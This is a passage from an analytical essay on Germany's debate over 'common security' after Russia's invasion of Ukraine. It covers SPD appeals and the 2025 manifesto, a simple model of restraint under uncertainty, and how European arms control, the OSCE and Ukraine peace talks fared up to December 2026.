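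The four organisers did not ask Germany to stop arming Ukraine, whereas a better-known petition that February, by the journalist Alice Schwarzer and the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht, had opposed an "escalation of arms deliveries". But the four organisers did not say where the armies should stand during a ceasefire or when Russian troops would have to leave. This omission, carried over from the 2022 report, was harder to excuse by April 2023 because Russia had declared four more Ukrainian regions part of its territory the previous autumn.

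Braun took the argument to parliament in June, when the foreign affairs committee held a hearing on Germany's first National Security Strategy. In his written statement (Braun 2023), he called the strategy an "insecurity strategy" and recommended the 1982 report and its 2022 successor as a better basis. He closed with a list of demands that condensed the 2022 report's recommendations. The fourth item covered its proposals on cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles.

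Braun had a precedent for dealing with Russia during a war. After Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, told parliament that West Germany would keep its hand stretched out to Moscow. The treaties followed within two years. This is good evidence that talks can succeed soon after an act of aggression. However, the Soviet Union had invaded a country already in its own bloc, and the line dividing Europe did not move. In 2022 Russia was trying to move borders, so Germany could not win it over by promising to respect them.

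### Wolf's objection

The political scientist Reinhard Wolf attacked the appeal in July 2023 in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. He was responding to a common view on the German left that the war would not have happened if the West had shown more understanding for Moscow. According to the journal's summary, *Kurzgefasst* (2023), Wolf held that Russian and Western ideas of a European order had been incompatible before the war and still were. He argued that anyone who now wanted to build on common security had not understood the war's fundamental causes. In his view, a ceasefire or a half-baked compromise would at most interrupt the fighting, and Germany should support Ukraine for as long as Ukrainian society wanted to resist.

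This concerns the core of Palme's reasoning. The security dilemma arises between governments that would both be content if they felt safe. But a government that wants control over its neighbours may still want it when it feels perfectly safe. Restraint then does not address its motive, which is not fear, and makes the neighbours easier to take.

Another contributor to the journal had argued in February, in *Ein Jahr Krieg* (Blätter 2023), that NATO had never threatened Russia militarily, that nobody could encircle the largest country on earth, and that Russian leaders who claimed otherwise were mostly disguising their wish to expand. This is an incomplete answer to common security, because a government can be afraid without good reason and Palme never required a rival's fears to be justified. Russia left its border with NATO thinly defended in 2022, which is better evidence that its leaders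 were not mainly afraid of an attack.

### The reply of October 2023

Müller, Brandt, Braun and the political scientist Ulrich Brand replied in *Gemeinsame Sicherheit* (2023), arguing that common security matters even more today than it did in the Cold War. They cite the 2022 report as the updated version of Palme's programme, but say it has eight principles when it has six.

They conceded that Russia had attacked a sovereign country that had the right to defend itself, and that secret services and extreme nationalists had great influence over Russia's authoritarian government. They also wrote that there might be reasons for the claim that nobody could reach an understanding with Putin's system. But they thought NATO's expansion was part of the war's history, and that the West was also caught up in the logic of war.

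Their case for common security has ten points. Several concern the damage done by the war, which had killed or seriously wounded some 500,000 soldiers and settled into a stalemate. Others deal with the climate, poorer countries' distrust of Western motives, and Europe's dependence on the United States. These are reasons to want an agreement with Russia but, as Wolf objected, they don't show that Russia would want one or keep to it.

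The points about nuclear weapons are a better reply to him. Müller and colleagues warn that the war could get out of control at any time, while the treaties that once limited the two largest arsenals were ending. They want new agreements that include China and India and also cover cyber attacks and fully autonomous weapons. A nuclear war would destroy Russia, so its leaders have an interest in preventing one whether they are frightened or greedy. This supports arms control with an aggressor, as Palme's commission had recommended, but it does not show that Germany could share a wider European order with that aggressor.

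The four also pointed out that Putin had already made agreements during the war. Their best example was the deal that let Ukraine ship grain across the Black Sea, but Russia had withdrawn from it three months before their article appeared. They also mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and the March 2022 talks in Istanbul, which they thought had probably failed because the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, intervened. The editors of *Blätter* added a footnote citing an article that disputes this. The negotiators in Istanbul had agreed on an outline for Ukrainian neutrality but had not settled the hardest questions. This evidence suggests that Russia will make limited deals while they suit it.

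Wolf's phrase "as long as Ukrainian society wants to resist" made clear who should decide when to stop, which the appeal did not. The weakness of Wolf's position was that it didn't explain how the war might end if neither side could win, and the war was still going on three years after the exchange.

### A model of restraint under uncertainty

The two sides disagreed mainly about how likely Russia was to reciprocate restraint. A small model can illustrate how much depends on this, using invented numbers rather than estimates for Russia.

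Suppose that Germany has to choose between restraint and arming without knowing what kind of rival it faces. One kind wants only security and will show restraint if Germany does. The other is what the political scientist Herfried Münkler calls a revisionist power. Humanistische Union's *Wie man einen Revisionisten nicht befriedet* quotes his definition: a state that wants to change the status quo and will go to war for it if necessary. This kind arms whatever Germany does. The outcomes are worth the following to Germany:

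| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Germany arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome. Arming against a restrained rival is worse, because weapons cost money and spoil relations, and both sides arming is worse still. The worst outcome is showing restraint towards an aggressor.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival wants only security. Restraint brings Germany 4 with chance *p* and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Arming brings 3 with chance *p* and otherwise 2, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. Someone who thinks Russia is slightly more likely than not to want only security should still favour arming, because restraint against an aggressor brings Germany nothing, while arming brings 2.

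The invasion affects *p*, the chance that Russia wants only security. Suppose a German in 2021 put *p* at 80 percent, high enough to favour restraint. She thought a Russia that wanted only security would invade Ukraine in one case out of ten, and an aggressor in six out of ten. Out of 100 possible Russias, 8 of the 80 that want only security would then invade, as would 12 of the 20 aggressors. After the invasion, only those 20 cases remain possible, and *p* falls to 8 in 20, or 40 percent. Restraint is now worth 1.6 and arming 2.4, so she should favour arming, although the table and her reasoning are the same as before.

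A second German might also start at 80 percent but believe that NATO's expansion could have frightened even a defensive Russia into war. If he thinks that four in ten of the security-seeking Russias would have invaded, 32 of them remain, against the same 12 aggressors, and *p* is still about 73 percent. He can therefore go on recommending restraint after the invasion. This is why the causes of the war mattered so much to both Wolf and his opponents.

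Wolf would presumably say that *p* had been low for years and that the invasion made this obvious. Many on the left came to agree. In May 2022 the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (2022), the foundation close to the Left party, published an analysis that described Russia as trying to control its whole neighbourhood and impose its repressive system on other countries. Defenders of common security could reply that *p* is not fixed, since Western policy can make a Russian government more or less inclined to compromise.

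They could also disagree about the payoffs in the table. A rival that wants only security may arm in response to Germany's arming, which is the security dilemma. Arming would then be worth 2 to Germany against either kind of rival, and the threshold for restraint would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. The first German, at 40 percent, would still be below the threshold and would still arm.

The nuclear danger makes a bigger difference. Bahr described common security as the political thinking of the atomic age, in a 1986 passage reprinted by the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung (2023). If an arms race is likely to end in nuclear war, 2 is far too high a value for it. At 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. At 0, when an arms race is as bad as facing an aggressor unarmed, restraint is better for any *p* above zero. Any danger that both countries share, whether from warheads or another technology, changes the payoffs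 in the same way. Wolf's side would answer that deterrence has kept the nuclear peace for decades, and that most Ukrainians or Estonians would prefer a tense standoff to occupation.

In *Das Ende der Illusionen* (Internationale Politik 2026), a critic of Angela Merkel's government argues that Germany showed restraint after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that this encouraged the larger war. Had the Kremlin expected serious sanctions, German weapons for Ukraine and an end to German gas purchases, it might have decided against invading. Dembinski and Spanger had already objected to such arguments. They wrote that the only evidence is that Russia did not behave as Germany had hoped, which does not prove that German policy was the cause. They are right that nobody can prove it. But Russia expected to face few consequences, and it is hard to see how years of mild German reactions could have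 had no part in that.

The model also leaves out time. A government can begin with strong defences, offer small agreements and see whether the rival keeps them. In 2024 the peace researchers Nicole Deitelhoff and Christopher Daase proposed something similar in three phases, starting with deterrence and arms for Ukraine, then moving to coexistence with limits on military options, and finally to a cooperative order. Dembinski and Spanger complain that this amounts to arming in order to disarm, and that the first phase follows a different logic from the others. That is a fair description, but NATO's missile decision of 1979 also combined arming with the pursuit of disarmament, and it led to a treaty.

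### The manifesto of June 2025

The quarrel inside the SPD had become bitter well before the manifesto. In March 2024 Mützenich asked in parliament whether it was time to think about how to freeze the war and later end it. Six days later, five historians who were party members, including Heinrich August Winkler and Jan Behrends, wrote to the SPD's executive. They complained that the party had never honestly examined its mistakes over Russia and still romanticised Bahr's foreign policy. Bahr's admirers in the Willy Brandt Circle, a group of intellectuals close to the party, dismissed the letter as generalities without usable proposals.

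In February 2025 the SPD won only 16.4 percent of the vote, its worst national result since 1887. It entered a coalition under the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, and Mützenich stepped down as leader of its parliamentary group. In June he and about 120 other Social Democrats published *Friedenssicherung in Europa durch Verteidigungsfähigkeit, Rüstungskontrolle und Verständigung*, a manifesto of the SPD-Friedenskreise (peace circles), a network of party groups that discuss peace policy. Peter Brandt, Müller and many others from the 2023 appeal signed it. Five of the SPD's 120 members of parliament were among the signatories.

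The signatories called common security the only responsible way to prevent war across ideological divides. They did not mention Palme or the 2022 report, and they had moved away from the report's positions on several points.

| Subject | The 2022 report | The 2025 manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Deterrence has "categorically failed" | Germany needs capable armed forces, and Europe must be able to defend itself without the United States |
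| Military spending | Cut it by 2 percent a year | No fixed target of 3.5 or 5 percent of GDP |
| Ukraine | An immediate ceasefire, with nothing on self-defence | A quick end to the killing, support for Ukraine's claims under international law, and talks with Russia once the guns are silent |
| Medium-range missiles | A moratorium on land-based deployments in Europe | No new American missiles in Germany |
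| First use of nuclear weapons | Every nuclear power should rule it out | The same, in declarations binding under international law |
| How to begin | Trust and public pressure | Small practical steps, with trust to follow |

The last row is a real improvement. The signatories suggested starting with limits on further escalation, minimum humanitarian standards, and technical cooperation on disaster relief or cyber security, which governments can do while they distrust each other. In the model, Germany would also learn something about *p* from each step at little risk.

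The signatories' acceptance of defence matters for the same reason. Good defences make it less dangerous to misjudge an aggressor. If Russia could not get far, so that restraint against an aggressor were worth 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Even the first German, with her 40 percent, could then favour restraint. The signatories claimed that Europe was already in this position, since NATO's European members were clearly superior to Russia in conventional forces even without American help.

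This is true in numbers of soldiers and weapons, but European armies relied on the United States for much of their satellite intelligence, air transport and ability to strike at long range, so they were weaker than the numbers suggest. It is also difficult to say which weapons count as defensive. The political scientist Moegling (2025) sympathises with the manifesto but raises this problem in *„Die ewig Gestrigen der Sicherheits- und Außenpolitik“?*. Patriot batteries mainly protect, and the missiles that the United States planned to station in Germany mainly threaten, but an army can use tanks, artillery and armed drones for both. Advocates of non-offensive defence had the same problem in the 1980s.

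The demand about missiles is the least convincing. The signatories warned that new American missiles would make Germany a target from the first hour of a war. They did not mention Russian missiles, although Russia had fired a new medium-range one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Palme's reasoning supports a bargain over both sides' missiles, and Russia has less reason to negotiate about its own if Germany gives up the American ones beforehand.

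### Objections to the manifesto

Boris Pistorius, the SPD defence minister, called the manifesto a "denial of reality" and accused its signatories of abusing people's wish for peace. Michael Roth, a Social Democrat who had chaired parliament's foreign affairs committee, found it tearful and self-righteous. A Christian Democrat compared the signatories' ability to learn about Russia to that of a brain-dead person. Moegling sees such attacks as a sign that German democracy was coming under strain. Some were certainly nasty, but newspapers printed the manifesto's arguments at length, and well-known people, including the former bishop Margot Käßmann, defended it.

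One of the more serious objections Moegling collected was that Putin was bombing Ukraine instead of negotiating, and that the signatories had no proposal for dealing with a government that refused open-ended talks. Moegling himself notes that in the spring and summer of 2025 Russia turned down compromises while stepping up its air attacks. The signatories had asked for more diplomacy without saying what Germany should do if Russia refused it again.

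Critics also thought, with some justification, that the manifesto was too lenient on Russia about the causes of the war. It called Russia's attack a breach of international law. But as earlier events that had undermined Europe's order, it listed NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, neglected promises of nuclear disarmament and arms treaties abandoned mostly by the United States. It omitted Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 and Russia's seizure of Crimea.

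The Austrian essayist Robert Misik made a different complaint in Social Europe's *Navigating Uncertainty*. Every page of the manifesto carried Willy Brandt's saying that peace is not everything, but without peace everything is nothing. Misik pointed out that Brandt had also said freedom mattered most to him besides peace, and that the word appears in the manifesto only in the phrase "fundamental freedoms". He still thought détente with dictatorships was worth trying, and he understood why people asked whether an unjust peace might be better than an endless war. But he said it is easier to negotiate with armed gangsters if you are armed too.

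### The party congress

The SPD met in Berlin from 27 to 29 June 2025, two days after NATO's leaders agreed to raise spending on defence and related purposes to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Nobody proposed a vote on the manifesto. According to Moegling, the committee that screens motions had let through very few on foreign policy, and the signatories probably thought a motion of their own would have no chance.

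Klingbeil, by then vice-chancellor and finance minister, answered them from the podium. He said that being a party of peace meant something different in 2025 than it had in the 1980s, because "Putin is not Gorbachev". Moegling replies that nobody had claimed he was. But the signatories had cited the 1987 treaty between Gorbachev and Reagan as proof that common security works, so Klingbeil was entitled to ask whether they had a similar partner in Moscow.

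His comparison misses the earlier part of the SPD's history. Brandt negotiated his treaties with Brezhnev, who had crushed the reform movement in Prague and was no Gorbachev either. The historian Bernd Rother, whom Dembinski and Spanger quote, had put the objection better the year before. He wrote that Brezhnev and Putin were both dictators, but that one cannot negotiate with Putin as with Brezhnev, because Putin wants to change existing borders, which Brezhnev wanted to keep.

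The closest the congress came to testing support for common security was a vote on a late motion against any permanent, rigid commitment to spend 5 percent of GDP on arms. The motion failed, but 35 percent of the delegates supported it. That figure overstates support for common security, because a delegate could reject the target to protect pensions or schools, or because a fixed percentage seemed a poor way to plan an army, and still agree with Klingbeil about Putin. The newspaper *taz* reported that younger delegates in particular spoke against the manifesto and its hopes for better relations with Russia. The congress also passed a motion against ever again importing gas through the Nord Stream pipelines.

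Klingbeil was re-elected as co-leader with 64.9 percent, although he had no opponent. Moegling suspects that supporters of the peace circles voted against him. The share who withheld their support almost exactly matched the share who backed the spending motion, which is consistent with his suspicion. But the Warsaw think tank OSW gives other reasons in *Germany* (2025). Support for Ukraine was one of several grievances. Many members also resented that Klingbeil had gathered more power after a historic defeat and seemed to blame it on his former co-leader, Saskia Esken.

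### The argument reopens in 2026

The peace circles stayed active after the congress and in September 2026 published a book, *Gemeinsame Sicherheit heute!* ("Common security today!"), edited by two of the manifesto's signatories, Gernot Erler and Ralf Stegner. Fersen (2026), in *Das Manifest geht auf Tour*, traces its main idea to Palme's 1982 report and counts more than 18,000 signatures under the manifesto, which anyone can sign. The SPD had about 358,000 members at the end of 2024. Almost 200 people came to a reading in Freiburg in October.

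Events in the party have helped them more than the book has. Klingbeil's co-leader, Bärbel Bas, resigned on 12 October, and he had to call a special congress, which will elect a new leadership around the turn of the year. The Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, one of the peace circles, announced in its *November Newsletter* (2026) that no candidate could expect its support without talking about peace. The group also wants a moratorium on arms spending.

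The party's leaders have accommodated some of this. ntv's *SPD will Außenpolitik neu ausrichten* (2026) reported in October that they plan to revise foreign and security policy at the special congress, with "robust détente" as the goal. In early November several members of parliament called for a change of course, according to *SPD-Abgeordnete wollen Kurswechsel in der Ukraine-Politik* (2026). One of them was Isabel Cademartori, who co-leads the party in Baden-Württemberg and is much younger than most signatories of the 2023 appeal. *SPD-Fraktion plant kontroverse Friedensveranstaltung* (2026) reports that the parliamentary group has scheduled a debate on Europe's peace order for 8 December.

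Mützenich has meanwhile been trying out a more modest term, "coexistence". *Kann „Koexistenz“ als Markenkern sozialdemokratischer Außen- und Sicherheitspolitik neu belebt werden?* (Schulze, 2026) describes a September meeting in Osnabrück on whether coexistence could again become the core of the SPD's foreign policy. Coexistence requires less than common security, since two states can leave each other alone without caring whether the other feels safe. Rother thinks even this is more than Putin offers. Mützenich wants to find out through talks, and in October he urged European governments to build on a meeting between the German and Russian foreign ministers and open talks with Moscow, "although Putin is not ready" (ntv, *Mützenich dringt auf europäische Russland-Gespräche*, 2026).

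## European security from 2022 to 2026, measured against the report

Ten weeks before the invasion, Russia set out its own idea of European security in a text, parts of which read like the work of Palme's commission. Governments that distrusted calls for a common security order, as Mützenich's critics in Berlin did, could cite that text to support their view.

### Russia's draft treaties

On 17 December 2021 the Russian foreign ministry published two draft treaties, one with the United States and one with NATO. Some articles in the NATO draft resembled what a peace researcher might propose. Under them, the parties would affirm that they did not regard one another as adversaries, set up telephone hotlines and refrain from strengthening their security at the expense of others.

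Under Russia's other proposals, NATO would admit no more members, including Ukraine, and would end its military activity in Ukraine. Countries that belonged to the alliance on 27 May 1997, when NATO and Russia signed a cooperation agreement, could keep no more forces elsewhere in Europe than they had there on that date. In practice, allied troops would leave the 14 countries that joined later. YAC News' *Zelenskyy warns talks reopen Russia's push to roll back NATO* (2026) puts the number at 16, because Finland and Sweden have since joined. Russia accepted the same limit on its own forces abroad, but it could station any number of troops on its side of the Estonian border.

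Russia justified these demands by appealing to indivisible security. The leaders of the OSCE states had stated the principle most fully in Istanbul in 1999, in a paragraph that also affirmed every state's right to choose its alliances and ruled out spheres of influence. In January 2022 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained in a letter to his Western colleagues that they quoted only the right to choose. Western governments did emphasize that right, but Russia's drafts would have denied it to Ukraine entirely. No body existed to decide when one country's alliance harms another country, so each side could cite the paragraph against the other.

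The American reply that month included an offer in keeping with the Palme commission's idea of common security. Russia suspected that NATO's missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland could also launch Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States offered to let Russia verify that there were no Tomahawks at the sites, in return for similar access to two missile bases in Russia. It was also willing to discuss the meaning of indivisible security. Russia answered on 17 February that its demands were a package and had to be taken as a whole, and it invaded a week later. If Russia had been worried mainly about missiles in Romania, it would have had good reason to explore the offer before invading.

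After Russia invaded Ukraine, many officials in countries near Russia took any talk of equal security or mutual restraint as a demand for concessions. Two months after the invasion, the Olof Palme International Center and its partners wrote that "when your counterpart is not secure, you will not be secure either", which they meant as a reason for both sides to hold back. But readers in Tallinn or Warsaw had just seen Russia use nearly the same idea to claim a say over who could defend them.

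### Security without Russia, or with it

*Building European Security Against Russia* (Raik and Hurt, 2022), written for the Estonian think tank ICDS nine months into the war, argued for leaving Russia out of Europe's security order. It argued that Russia would not give up its wish for a sphere of influence or become a stable democracy in the foreseeable future, so Europe should plan for a lasting threat.

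Raik and Hurt pointed out that inclusion had already been tried for years. Russia belonged to the OSCE, the NATO-Russia Council and, until 2014, the G8, and it held summits with the EU twice a year. It still went to war with Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014. They also argued that the Soviet Union gradually accepted the limits of its sphere of influence during the Cold War, whereas Putin's Russia wants to regain lost territory and return to something like the great-power concert of the years before 1914. They concluded that countries left between the two sides are a source of instability, and that the EU and NATO should both work towards admitting Ukraine.

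Raik and Hurt also wanted NATO to move to forward defence in the Baltic states, where it had kept small "tripwire" forces and expected to win back any lost ground once reinforcements came. After Russian troops killed and tortured civilians in Bucha and other occupied towns, even a few weeks of occupation seemed unacceptable to Estonians. NATO has largely made this change. In June 2022 it named Russia the most significant and direct threat to its members, and Germany is building up a permanent brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania.

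The case against excluding Russia holds even if Putin can't be trusted. Russia keeps its nuclear weapons and its borders whether or not it is invited to meetings, so the risk of an accident remains. According to a later BBC report, a Russian pilot fired at a British surveillance plane carrying up to 30 people over the Black Sea in September 2022, after misreading an ambiguous message from his controller. The missile missed. Two months later a missile killed two people in a Polish village. Early news reports blamed Russia, but it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. In both cases officials had to establish quickly what had happened, which is easier if they can call someone on the other side.

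Excluding Russia also creates a problem of timing, because any country joining NATO may be exposed until it becomes a member, and Russia has most reason to attack before then. In April 2008 NATO promised Ukraine and Georgia that they would become members one day, but set no date and gave them no protection. The war in Georgia began four months later. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1997 that enlarging NATO would inflame Russian nationalism. A Russian government that expects to be excluded whatever it does also has little to gain by changing course.

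Raik and Hurt partly answer this last point, since they expect the West to adjust if Russia becomes democratic and gives up its empire. Finland's experience supports them on the problem of timing. It joined NATO within eleven months of applying, Russia did not attack it, and the alliance's land border with Russia roughly doubled. But Finland was at peace and Russia's army was busy in Ukraine, so Finland's case is not a good guide to Ukraine's.

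The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Estonia's evidence supports an alliance without Russia and gives Russia no claim to a veto over its neighbours, but it is no reason to refuse a hotline or an inspection. NATO made a similar distinction in its 2022 strategy, which kept channels to Moscow open to reduce risks.

### A second Helsinki process

Governments openly refused some of the 2022 report's proposals, which is evidence of what they wanted. A few proposals were seriously tried and failed, which is better evidence of whether common security works. Others never reached negotiations, which shows only that the publishers had little influence or that governments were busy with something else.

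The proposal for a second Helsinki process was also neglected. Finland chaired the OSCE in 2025 and held a conference in Helsinki on 31 July, the eve of the fiftieth anniversary of the Helsinki Final Act, where it launched a fund for voluntary contributions to the organisation. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued in a video address that the world should aim for regime change in Russia. Nobody had a mandate to negotiate new principles, and no major government had asked for one.

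By then the OSCE was struggling to do its ordinary work because its decisions need the consent of all 57 members. Russia withheld its consent in March 2022 to end the mission that had monitored the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and later to stop Estonia from chairing the organization in 2024. The OSCE suits common security because it includes rivals as equals, but this also allows any one of them to block its work.

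The OSCE's foreign ministers met in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4 December 2026. The meeting opened with a call for "dialogue and co-operative security" (OSCE, 2026). *Russia-Ukraine tensions flare as OSCE meets in “critical state”* (Graham, 2026) reported that Lavrov and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, both stayed away. The day before, Russian attacks had killed at least 21 people in Ukraine and damaged the German embassy in Kyiv. Germany's foreign minister told the Russian delegation to end the war, and the Russian deputy minister blamed NATO and Europe's elites for fuelling it.

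The ministers left without choosing a chair for 2027, although six countries had offered to serve. Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026) quotes the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel's warning that without a chair there would be no meetings, no decisions and no dialogue. Members had until 31 December to agree. But Fasel also said that the 2026 budget was the organisation's first in five years, and that members had approved the 2027 budget earlier than any other in two decades. Russia must have consented to both, so it apparently still sees some use in the OSCE.

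### Military spending

The UN General Assembly held no special session on disarmament in 2023 or 2024, so governments never had to vote on cutting their military budgets by 2 percent a year. The nearest thing to a response was a study of how rising military budgets hinder the UN's development goals, which the UN Secretary-General published in September 2025 at the request of member states.

SIPRI estimated world military spending at about $2.7 trillion in 2024, up 9.4 percent in real terms from 2023 and the steepest rise since at least 1988. A first cut of 2 percent from the 2023 level would have brought it to about $2.4 trillion instead. Russia raised its spending by an estimated 38 percent in 2024, so a Polish or Estonian minister who proposed the cut at home would have had to explain why Russia was likely to make it too.

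In June 2025 in The Hague, NATO adopted a spending target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Members are to spend 3.5 percent on their armed forces and other core defence, and up to 1.5 percent on related areas such as roads, bridges, cyber defence and industry. Military aid to Ukraine counts toward the target. A country that starts at 2 percent would have to raise core defence spending almost 6 percent a year faster than its economy grows to reach 3.5 percent in ten years.

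NATO's 2025 target measures what governments spend rather than what they need, and it contains no offer to Russia. Supporters of common security could have pressed these weaknesses harder. When NATO decided on new missiles in 1979, it also offered to negotiate about them. In 2025 it did not tell Moscow what Russia could do to make the spending increase smaller. Russia's conduct makes an early deal unlikely, but an offer would have had little downside and would have shown the alliance's own voters what the money was for.

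### Missiles and nuclear talks

NATO had refused a moratorium on intermediate-range missiles before the 2022 report came out, and afterwards both sides moved further from one. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that the United States would deploy such missiles in Germany from 2026. Several European governments began work on missiles of their own. On 4 August 2025 Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by the limits it said it had been observing. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729, the missile that had led the United States to leave the INF Treaty. NATO's reason for refusing the moratorium therefore looks sound. An offer with inspections might have been worth testing, but Russia's offer and the report's recommendation both came too late to save the treaty.

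The talks between Washington and Moscow on strategic stability are the best test of the Palme commission's advice against linking arms control to a rival's conduct. The United States went against this advice first, when it suspended the talks after the invasion. It returned to the commission's principle in June 2023, when Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered nuclear talks without preconditions, despite the war. Russia rejected the principle in January 2024, when its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, turned down the offer on the grounds that Russia could not discuss arms control while the West was supporting Ukraine.

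New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to respect its limits. In September 2025 he proposed that both countries observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

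The talks therefore count as tried and failed, and both sides share the blame. Putin's last offer did not include inspections, so American officials would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, but it would have kept a limit in place with almost no disadvantage to either side. On the day the treaty ended, the two countries agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which had lapsed in 2021. This is much less than arms control, but the incidents of 2022 showed that such channels are useful.

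The rest of the nuclear programme, and some neighbouring proposals, fared as follows.

| Proposal in 2022 | What happened | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the Iran nuclear deal | Talks to revive it stalled in 2022; Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025 | Tried and failed |
| Bring the nuclear test ban into force | Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 | Rejected |
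| No first use by any nuclear power | China proposed a treaty in 2024; Russia widened its own conditions for nuclear use that November | Rejected by most |
| Nuclear powers to observe meetings of the treaty banning nuclear weapons | None came to the meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2025 | Rejected |
| Revisit a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe | No government opened talks; Russia began moving nuclear weapons into Belarus in 2023 | Not taken up |
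| Restore the Open Skies Treaty | Neither the United States nor Russia rejoined | Not taken up |
| A political declaration against explosive weapons in populated areas | More than 80 states endorsed one in Dublin in November 2022 | Adopted |

The declaration in the last row is a success, but Common Security 2022 deserves little credit for it because Ireland had been leading the negotiations since 2019. Russia did not endorse it and has gone on bombing Ukrainian cities, so the declaration has not protected the people who needed it most.

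### Landmines and cluster munitions

Common Security 2022 asked governments to revitalise disarmament treaties in general but did not mention landmines or cluster munitions. In April 2022 the bans on these weapons must have seemed safe, because no country had ever left either treaty. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, with the last withdrawal taking effect in February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties.

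Ukraine announced in the summer of 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban treaty. It could not withdraw, because the treaty binds a country at war until the fighting ends. The drafters wrote that clause for such cases, and it is doubtful whether the suspension is lawful.

Russia never joined either treaty, and the five governments argued that they could not deny themselves a weapon that the likely attacker uses freely. Their open rejection of disarmament exposes a conflict between the two kinds of security that the 2022 report tried to combine. Mines along the Finnish border do not threaten Russia, since nobody can invade with them. Advocates of non-offensive defence in the 1980s looked for weapons like this. A minefield is less provocative than the missiles Germany wanted, which makes it better by the standard of 1982, but it is much worse for human security because mines keep killing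 farmers and children for decades after a war.

### The Ukraine talks in December 2026

Common Security 2022 called most urgently for a ceasefire. In March 2025 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a complete 30-day ceasefire, but Russia did not. The two sides agreed only to stop attacking energy facilities for a month, and each soon accused the other of breaking the deal.

Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, for the first time since February. ABC News' *US-led peace talks for Russia and Ukraine will look at security guarantees* (2026) reported beforehand that they would discuss guarantees for both sides, which sounds like common security. For its own security, Russia made the familiar demand to discuss NATO's return to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire, according to YAC News' *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine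 ceasefire* (2026). Lippold (2026), in *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?*, a personal newsletter, adds that Russia wanted Britain and France to stop protecting other Europeans with their nuclear weapons. Lippold finds progress only on prisoner exchanges and local truces, and the worst deadlock over the part of the Donbas that Russia claims but has not captured.

The Europeans were in Abu Dhabi but did not take part in the talks. The European Council's *Statement on today's meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026) records a separate meeting with the Americans, the Ukrainians and NATO. Moscow later offered the EU direct consultations on security, but the EU declined, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

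In the Bundesregierung's *Joint Statement* (2026) of 19 November, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine ruled out agreements on wider European security while Russia continued its war. Ukraine would get legally binding guarantees once a ceasefire began. These could include long-term military aid, a European-led force in Ukraine with American support, and a commitment to "take measures to restore peace and security" if Russia attacked again. That wording leaves each country to decide whether to fight. Russia opposes any foreign troops in Ukraine.

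European security from 2022 to 2026 has relied mostly on deterrence. The cooperative measures are smaller and resemble those Blechman recommended to readers of the 2022 report. The German government and its partners asked Russia for a winter truce on energy targets and another truce to let food exports leave the Black Sea. They also expect to take part in an American-led system to monitor and verify a ceasefire. Diplomats told Graham that the OSCE could help guarantee a peace, but it could hardly organise this without a chair.

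Sanctions could serve the same purpose. Nowakowsky (2026) reports in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* that European governments have agreed on a format for negotiations in which they would lift sanctions step by step as Russia complied with a peace agreement. The EU is working on a way to restore them immediately if Russia broke the agreement. This would limit what Europe would lose by misjudging Russia. Russia would have to trust the EU not to restore the sanctions on a pretext. The monitors would therefore matter to both sides, because they would establish who broke the ceasefire.

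The same plan has separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and the future of European security. The last group would include Russia, Ukraine, the United States, five European countries, the EU and NATO. It is the closest European governments have come to a second Helsinki process, though it is a year late and leaves out most of the OSCE's members.

In the Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026), the Europeans and Ukraine said on 4 December that they were ready and asked Russia to name a date. The Kremlin replied the next day that it was waiting for the Europeans to explain their position and had not decided which of them were worth talking to, according to h.ua's *Україна, ЄС, НАТО та E5 узгодили позицію для переговорів із Росією* (2026).

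The Trump administration is in more of a hurry and wants Kyiv to reach a deal by January, according to media reports relayed in UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026). It has already eased some restrictions on Russian energy, which weakens the offer of gradual relief. Nowakowsky reports that, as of 7 December, Russia had not accepted the format and European officials still disagreed about whether to discuss NATO's relations with Moscow before or after a ceasefire.

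## Support for common security outside European governments

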